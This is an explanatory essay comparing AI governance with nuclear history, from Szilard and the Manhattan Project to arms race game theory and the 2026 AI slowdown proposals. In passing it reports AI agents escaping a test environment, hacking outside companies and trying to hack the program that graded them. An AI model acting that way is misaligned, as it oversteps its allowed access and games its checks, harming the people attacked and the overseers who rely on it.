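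The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, faces the problem that defeated Szilard. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

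akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, explained that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Joliot-Curie had no such knowledge about his rivals. A physicist in Paris who had seen Fermi's and Bohr's names on a public list would have had less reason to think the pact was a private venture.

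His other worry remains, because a company that slows down can still lose to one that does not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls SpaceX, which owns xAI, the one conspicuous absence from the letter. He also quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed but only 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Szilard asked Joliot-Curie to give up a publication, whereas the people who signed the letter have given up nothing so far.

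### The letter to Roosevelt

When secrecy failed, Szilard tried to keep Germany from being the only country with a bomb. He drafted the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard, and The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* adds that Szilard valued that Einstein was not afraid of looking foolish.

*Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) begins with this letter. Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, writes that it "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". In his account, the project's physicists knew the risks better than anyone and saw science moving faster than society's ability to set limits, but lacked the power to impose any. He says AI researchers are now raising the same kind of alarm.

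Grace's study gives the letter a smaller part. The letter alerted Roosevelt and led him to set up the uranium committee, but little happened for two years, and the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. This fits Wellerstein's account, in which British calculations did more to speed up the work. Posner's comparison of the scientists' feelings still holds, but the letter is a poor example of how much a famous scientist's warning can do.

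The letter is also an odd model for anyone who wants AI researchers to urge restraint, because in it Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about a dangerous technology and urged him to develop it first. AI companies can combine the same two messages by describing superintelligence as a grave danger and then arguing that they are the safest people to build it.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

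In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released by this fusion might then heat the nitrogen nearby until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world.

Such a fire would go out if the hot gas lost more energy as radiation than fusion added to it. Hans Bethe and others worked through the problem and found that the loss would be larger. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a 1946 report. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) explains that they considered a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, electrons would pass so much energy to light that the reaction could not sustain itself.

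*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reports that an interviewer later asked Bethe whether he had thought about the danger while watching the Trinity test. Bethe said no, and agreed that he had been completely certain.

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, describes the episode differently. In his comment on the letter, he wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway. He fears that competition with China will lead AI developers to take similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that physicists at Los Alamos had already ruled this out by calculation. The worry was also mainly about nitrogen, not oxygen. Zhao may be right about how an arms race affects people's judgement, but this episode is weak evidence for it.

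A calculation can contain a mistake, however. For that reason, the philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) looks for insights that apply to AI, is among those who still consider the Trinity test reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance that the atmosphere would burn if there was one. The overall risk would have been 1 in 100,000. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that the most he would have accepted was about three in a million, less than a third of that risk.

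Such an error occurred in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The 1946 report ended by recommending further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark asks AI companies to do a similar calculation and work out a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence will escape human control. He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the will to set common safety rules.

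Today's estimates of the risk from AI are very different from Bethe's result. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gives even odds that humanity will die out, but only because he hasn't "got a clue" what the true odds are, as Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. These are informed judgements, but no known law connects the size of a model to the chance that it kills everyone.

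One conclusion is that the precedent is weak. The physicists had a specific mechanism and could check every step. Anyone who disputed the result could have argued about how fast nitrogen fuses. Two people who put the risk from AI at 5% and 50% may disagree about politics, human nature and the future of computing, and no agreed calculation can settle their disagreement. On this view, using the word "risk" for both the physicists' figure and the AI estimates makes the estimates, which are guesses, seem more rigorous than they are. It would also be unreasonable to demand proof that the risk is below three in a million for every new technology, since nobody could supply it for most of them.

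The opposite conclusion is that the present case is worse. In 1945 the physicists had a strong argument that the disaster would not happen. AI developers have no comparable argument, and some of them consider a disaster fairly likely. Hubinger's 10% is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that it does not matter whether people put the risk at 10% or 0.1%, because neither level is "remotely acceptable". Nate Soares of MIRI argues that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilization, the authorities would close it at once.

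Both conclusions are partly right. The ignition episode doesn't help us estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, and Tegmark's constant would be a survey of opinion until somebody finds a better method. But the episode does show that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to proceed. The physicists who wanted to explode the bomb took it on themselves to show that the atmosphere would not ignite, without waiting for those who were worried to prove that it would.

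*Forestalling atmospheric ignition* suggests that a physicist who cannot rule out the danger by calculation look for a safer experiment, such as reaching fusion temperatures in a laboratory machine. AI developers can similarly test weaker models. But a more capable model may behave differently from a weaker one, whereas nitrogen obeys the same laws in a small machine as in the sky. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote beside his signature on the July letter that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

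### Rotblat and the researchers who resign

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He had joined the work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. They had no good evidence and let him go, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

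Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. His departure did not slow the bomb's development, and because he kept silent, it could not persuade anyone else. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

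AI researchers who resign can say why. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). More than 100 million people viewed his post, and senators from both American parties responded within about two days.

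Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, warns against reading too much into that number. More senior people had said much the same before, and Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so Coxon's warning reached an audience already angry at the industry. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

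The most useful part of Rotblat's example is his reasoning. He had a condition for taking part, and he left when it no longer held. Many people at AI companies have a similar condition, since they think somebody less careful will build superintelligence if they don't. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. A researcher who works for this reason could decide in advance what evidence about competitors would make them stop. They would have a harder time than Rotblat, because Germany was a single opponent and lost the war, while an AI company has several rivals and new ones can appear.

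### The Franck Report and the petition

By 1945 the scientists at Compton's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work for the bomb and had time to think about its use. Their two main concerns, according to CERN Courier, were the bombing of a Japanese city and how to control and inspect nuclear materials later. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report proposing that the United States first show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. The committee argued that a surprise attack would make the United States lose the trust it needed for an international agreement and would start an arms race.

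Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard had already asked Einstein to get him a meeting with Roosevelt, but the president died in April before it could take place. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, where General Groves delayed it, and Truman did not see it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

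Neither document changed the decision. The Franck committee was right to expect an arms race, though nobody can show that a demonstration would have prevented one. The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. Their lobbying helped put American atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, although the first plans for international control failed.

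This history makes "Oppenheimer moment" a confusing phrase. Christopher Nolan, who directed the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, said that leading AI researchers used it to describe their own situation. The phrase suggests a scientist who is horrified by what he has made. But in the summer of 1945, when protest might still have mattered, Oppenheimer advised against a demonstration of the bomb and discouraged the circulation of Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Szilard or Franck would be a better model for researchers who want to act before a decision is made.

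The Chicago scientists also protested only weeks before the first bombs were completed. The July 2026 letter calls for earlier preparation. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote in support of the letter that nobody can safely invent a way to pace AI development "in the middle of a crisis". That month, Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, similarly warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*.

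The historian Timothy Garton Ash doubts that even such a disaster would be enough. In his August essay, he cites a Chatham House paper's forecast that governments will coordinate only after a major crisis, and he calls it too optimistic. He expects coordination to be hindered by companies competing for profit and by the United States and China competing for power. He approves of *Pacing the Frontier* but overstates its request when he describes it as a call for a slowdown.

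The arms race that followed Hiroshima gives his pessimism some support. But Hiroshima is a poor name for the disaster he has in mind, because the American government dropped the bomb on purpose and it worked as intended. His examples are AI agents that break out of tests and attack computer systems against their makers' wishes. An accident of that kind would raise the question of whether developers could control their system. The Chicago scientists asked whether anyone should use the bomb, and a deliberate attack with AI would raise the same question about AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, objects more broadly that equating AI with a nuclear attack is "misleadingly simple" and encourages all-or-nothing thinking.

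### Wartime command and commercial competition

The Chicago scientists worked for an army at war. They could object, but the army owned the bombs, and officials decided who would read the objections. AI researchers have more freedom. They can resign in public, publish their evidence, or bargain collectively with employers who compete to hire them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day, whereas Franck and Szilard got no such support from Groves.

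Posner's picture of powerless scientists fits some AI researchers much better than others. A junior engineer may be as helpless as a chemist at Oak Ridge. But Amodei runs Anthropic and can decide what it trains next, which makes him more like Groves than Szilard. When he signs a letter saying that development may become too fast to control, people can fairly ask what he will do about it himself.

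The usual answer is competition. The letter describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and if one did, the others might take its customers and staff. This is a serious answer to the demand that a company stop, but a weaker excuse for doing nothing, because a company can still let outsiders test its models, spend more of its computing power on safety, or promise to pause if its main rivals do too. Schulman wrote that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

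Greater freedom also makes the choice between staying and leaving harder. Rotblat left the project and lost any say in it, while Franck and Szilard stayed and were ignored. A cautious researcher who quits an AI company may leave it less cautious, and the company can hire a replacement. One who stays may help the company go faster while waiting for a chance to object. The events of 1945 do not show that either course is better, but they suggest finding out early who will make the decision and whether that person is obliged to listen.

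### Does the comparison flatter AI developers?

Sceptics object that comparing AI with the atomic bomb is good for business. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may respond mainly to the claim of power. Unlike the physicists, who had nothing to sell, many AI researchers own shares whose value depends on people believing that superintelligence is near.

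Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI. His case shows that at least one person gave up money to give the warning, but not that every executive who repeats it is free of commercial motives.

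A company's motive also does not settle whether its warning is true. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that cigarettes caused cancer, and people were right to distrust them, but it was medical evidence that showed the denials were false. Evidence should also decide the matter when a company has a financial reason to claim that its product is dangerous. Frightening people is a risky way to advertise, because it invites regulation and lawsuits.

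The objection is harder to answer when it concerns status instead of money. Comparing a programmer to Oppenheimer makes the programmer a tragic figure at the centre of history and gives little attention to the people of Hiroshima. It can also suggest that only the people who build the technology are fit to judge it. Researchers can warn of a danger without claiming Oppenheimer's role by saying exactly what might go wrong and how, as Teller did with nitrogen, so that others can check it.

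## The arms race

Companies that call superintelligence dangerous and build it anyway usually say that a rival would build it if they didn't. Politicians give the same reason for leaving those companies unregulated. Both have in mind something like the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which neither side would stop first.

### How the two arsenals grew

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons because each fears the other's build-up. Two countries that buy more warships because steel has become cheap are not in an arms race, since neither would change its orders if the other stopped.

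The American–Soviet contest largely fits the definition. Five months after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a weaker design in 1953. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile peaked at around 40,000 in the 1980s.

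Political scientists call the mechanism a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. A missile that a country builds to discourage an attack could also carry one out, so its rival has to plan for both.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, had already put the idea into equations in the 1930s. If x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms, then:

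dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. When kl is greater than ab, the reactions outweigh the restraint and both countries' stocks of arms grow without limit.

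Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States built or cut. In Richardson's terms, he thought that h, the Soviet motive to arm regardless of American weapons, was large and that l, the Soviet response to those weapons, was small. Some AI spending similarly belongs in g, the American counterpart of h, because cloud companies would want better models to sell even if China had no AI industry. A Chinese pause would not eliminate that spending.

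### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence analysts soon projected that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

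By September 1961 American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number at about four, so the missile gap was in the United States' favor.

The build-up continued anyway. Kennedy's administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles, and his successors built more than a thousand of those. Each side now had reason to be afraid, although the race had begun partly with a false belief. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

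The fear of a German atomic bomb was also mistaken, but people don't always exaggerate what a rival is doing. In the later 1960s American analysts repeatedly predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets then built. The missile gap shows only that a country can race hard against a rival whose progress it has greatly overestimated.

People can check some claims about an AI gap more easily than the CIA could count missiles in 1958, because anyone can test a model once a company has released it, although outsiders cannot test the models that companies keep to themselves. It is also less clear what to count than it was in 1960, when both sides of the argument knew it was about missiles. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while another has AI at work in more factories, hospitals and phones. He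 thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting one side break into weapons systems that the other cannot defend.

### A rival will build it anyway

People who apply the arms race analogy to AI conclude that stopping would give up the lead to a rival who carries on, without making anyone safer. Leavy (2026) makes roughly this case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, siding with President Trump against a proposal to slow down.

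Chinese researchers make the same argument. Liu Shengyu works at the Chinese company DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on its chips. In a blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because other companies' models would advance and end his career even if he slacked off.

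The argument depends on payoffs like those in this invented example. Countries A and B can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and end up with 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they'd get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't help, since each side gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

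But the table leaves out the danger that makes superintelligence worth arguing about. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0. Racing alone is now worth 4(1 − p), which is more than 3 only if p is below one quarter. With p at 40%, the table becomes:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0.6, B gets 2.4 |
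| **A races** | A gets 2.4, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.2, B gets 1.2 |

A now does better by pausing if it expects B to pause. If it expects B to race, it still does better by racing, because its expected payoff is 1.2 rather than 0.6. Mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable, so A's choice depends on how far it trusts B to pause. If A thinks that B will pause with probability q, pausing is the better choice when q is above (1 − p)/(3p), where p is the risk of disaster. At a 40% risk, A needs to think B is at least 50% likely to pause. At a 30% risk, it needs to be about 78% sure.

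Each country acts on its own estimate of the risk. If B puts the risk at 5%, it expects a payoff of 3.8 from racing alone and will race. Even if A is certain that the risk is 40%, its best response is to race too once it knows B's estimate. A false belief about the danger could start a race as easily as a false belief about the rival, such as the missile gap.

The threshold of one quarter comes from the invented payoffs, in which winning is worth a third more than a shared pause. Someone who thinks winning is only slightly better than a shared pause, say 4 against 3.8, should refuse to race alone at any risk above 5%. But someone who believes life under a rival's superintelligence would be little better than death will accept far more risk.

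The example also assumes that A's joining the race adds no danger if B is already racing. The argument that "they will build it anyway" depends on the same assumption, which may be false. Suppose each racer independently brings a probability p of disaster. If B races, A gets 2(1 − p)² by racing and 1 − p by pausing, so racing is better only if p is below one half. If p is higher, A should pause even if B never will.

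### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (first published in 2013). In it, teams choose how careful to be, not whether to race. Each team has a level of skill, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest skill minus its precautions builds the first powerful AI, and disaster is more likely the fewer precautions that team took. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would mind a rival's success. It grows most when risk-taking matters more than skill.

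They also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which seems to contradict McNamara. A leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, but may keep them if the rival's position is unknown. McNamara was thinking of a rival who turned out to be far behind, which is calming to learn. So openness about who is ahead may help or hurt, depending on how close the race is.

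Eoghan Stafford and two co-authors published a model of competition between states in 2022. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, explains that the model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. The model also suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Its stranger result is that investing in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner.

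The payoff example shows how that might happen. At a 30% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 2.8, so two countries that trust each other will both pause and face no risk. If safety research cuts the risk to 20%, racing alone is worth 3.2, so the pause breaks down and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%, even though the technology is safer.

These models don't measure the real world, and different payoffs would lead to different conclusions. They are still useful against the claim that restraint only loses, because in them the claim holds only when the risk of shared disaster is low or when nobody can trust a rival to stop. People who think the risk is high and cite the arms race as a reason to hurry therefore need to explain why such trust is impossible.

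### Is AI a weapon?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. Countries in an arms race spend rapidly growing sums on weapons, and military spending on AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, like electricity. A country might improve its AI to diagnose cancer or sell advertisements, and a rival that counted every such advance as a new weapon would fear things that posed no threat.

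Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Some prefer "technology race", and one compares it to the space race, in which the two superpowers competed largely for prestige. Many of them accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

A strong reply is that military competition is real whatever people call it. Armed forces want AI for drones and for attacks on computer networks, and knowing that the software is general-purpose does not help an officer defend against them. Scharre acknowledged this competition in the same article, warning that it could speed up warfare and weaken human control, and that the mere perception of a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing.

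The name still matters because it affects which activities people think they need to win at. A country competing in autonomous drones can regulate hiring software as it likes, but if the contest is over "AI", any rule about any use of it can look like a concession to the enemy. A superintelligence would make military and civilian uses harder to separate, since it would also be better than people at designing weapons. The argument based on AI's general purpose is therefore much stronger for the AI most firms use today than for the systems their leading suppliers hope to build.

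### What the phrase does to policy

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries feel insecure and discourages discussion of how to share the technology. An actual race adds the temptation to neglect safety. If somebody wins, a small group may hold a great deal of power.

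The first danger resembles the missile gap, when American talk about Soviet missiles helped produce American missiles and then more Soviet ones. The argument is plausible, though it is hard to know how much rhetoric contributes to any build-up. Kennedy might have ordered his 1,000 Minuteman missiles without talk of a gap, since the Air Force wanted far more.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines how people use the arms race metaphor to argue against regulation, rather than whether the metaphor is apt. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but it did not become law. In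 a submission to the US government that year, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri grants that AI raises real questions of national security. But he argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even if national security is all that matters, because it depends on three false assumptions.

1. *The lead will last.* The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up permanent protections for an advantage of a few months.
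2. *Rules slow innovation.* Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
3. *Speed makes the country safer.* Deregulation also removes the controls that keep powerful tools away from enemies and terrorists, and in the long run it means deploying systems that nobody can control.

Abiri's second point is the weakest. Tesla and BYD also benefited from subsidies and falling battery prices, and a rule that speeds up one industry may slow another. The first point describes 2024 and 2025 well, when rivals copied one another's advances within months. It might stop being true if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, since a small lead could then grow. But a country with such a lead would have even more reason to worry about control, which would strengthen Abiri's third point.

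The nuclear arms race did not always weaken safety rules. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how American engineers developed formal risk analysis during it. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate risks and elected governments should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now cite an arms race as a reason to set their own limits. Their history is selective, since the American and Soviet governments also exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air, but it shows that a country can regulate at home while facing a dangerous rival.

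### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, a leader in the race, had already signed the July letter from AI company employees. On 12 September 2026 he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

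His plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training, and thought that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

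Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown the same weekend, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. If restraint only made a company fall behind, they should have welcomed his call as a mistake and sped up. Their response fits the second payoff table better than the first, since people who see a high risk of disaster want to pause if others will. But they gave up nothing by agreeing in public, and a company that intended to keep racing might say the same in the hope that the others would slow down.

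Six days after the essay, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Rival companies that reach the better outcome in the table may be breaking the law, a risk the American and Soviet governments did not face during the Cold War. Each government could order its own factories to stop, and no customer could sue them for agreeing to do so.

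The White House responded on 29 September, less than three weeks after the call to slow down, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies accepted some of the proposed checks but no limit on their speed.

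On 30 November, Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

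The plan included some restraint that Anthropic would practise alone. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, citing Reuters, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is willing to wait alone for only a sixth to a quarter as long as it would if its competitors had to wait too, as one would expect of a company that fears losing ground. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem to mind, as its shares rose about 8% that morning, though one morning's trading is little evidence of how much a longer delay would hurt the company.

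Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had told the two companies in September that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He thought that liability for harm, rather than an approval system, should discipline companies. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

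Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders from newcomers. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would mostly hold back the leaders. His advice to slow down alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that America is in a race, because a company that slows down alone in a race loses. One can share his suspicion and still want rules. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

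### Beijing's answer

Bauschard reports that Amodei's September essay argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If China overtook them, Amodei wrote, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips, and the equipment to make them, to China.

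China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead, even though he accepted that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

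This is a security dilemma in the strict sense. People in San Francisco see a larger American lead as making it safe to slow down, but Beijing may see the same lead as a closing window, as Bauschard puts it. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. A pause that froze China in second place would also be worth less to China than to the United States. If China valued a mutual pause at 2 instead of 3, it would do better by racing alone whenever the risk of disaster was below one half.

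The wording may make this worse. A freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), said it was unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. But governments sometimes negotiate with rivals who insult them, as American and Soviet leaders did for decades, and Beijing would probably object to the chip controls even if the essay were more polite.

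Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day, when a reporter asked him about the American calls to slow down, he said that no single country or company could develop effective solutions on its own, as People's Daily's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports. He called for a global framework based on broad consensus, which is close to Amodei's third step but is not an agreement to slow down.

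The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Neither country would have to give up any lead to set up a hotline, so it is weak evidence that either would accept a pause.

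## Nuclear deterrence and arms control as models for governing AI

The United States and the Soviet Union never came to trust each other, but they found ways to make their arms race less likely to end in war. They kept weapons that could survive an attack, let each other's inspectors into a few factories, and worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Many people who fear a race to superintelligence hope to copy some of these measures.

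Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed what scholars take from nuclear history. She searched research databases and the web for English-language works that discuss AI alongside terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". She kept the 43 that study a nuclear case or theory and draw recommendations for AI from it, leaving out those that only comment on the comparison. They cover the first years of the atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic safety are the most hopeful. One suggests that AI developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear operators do.

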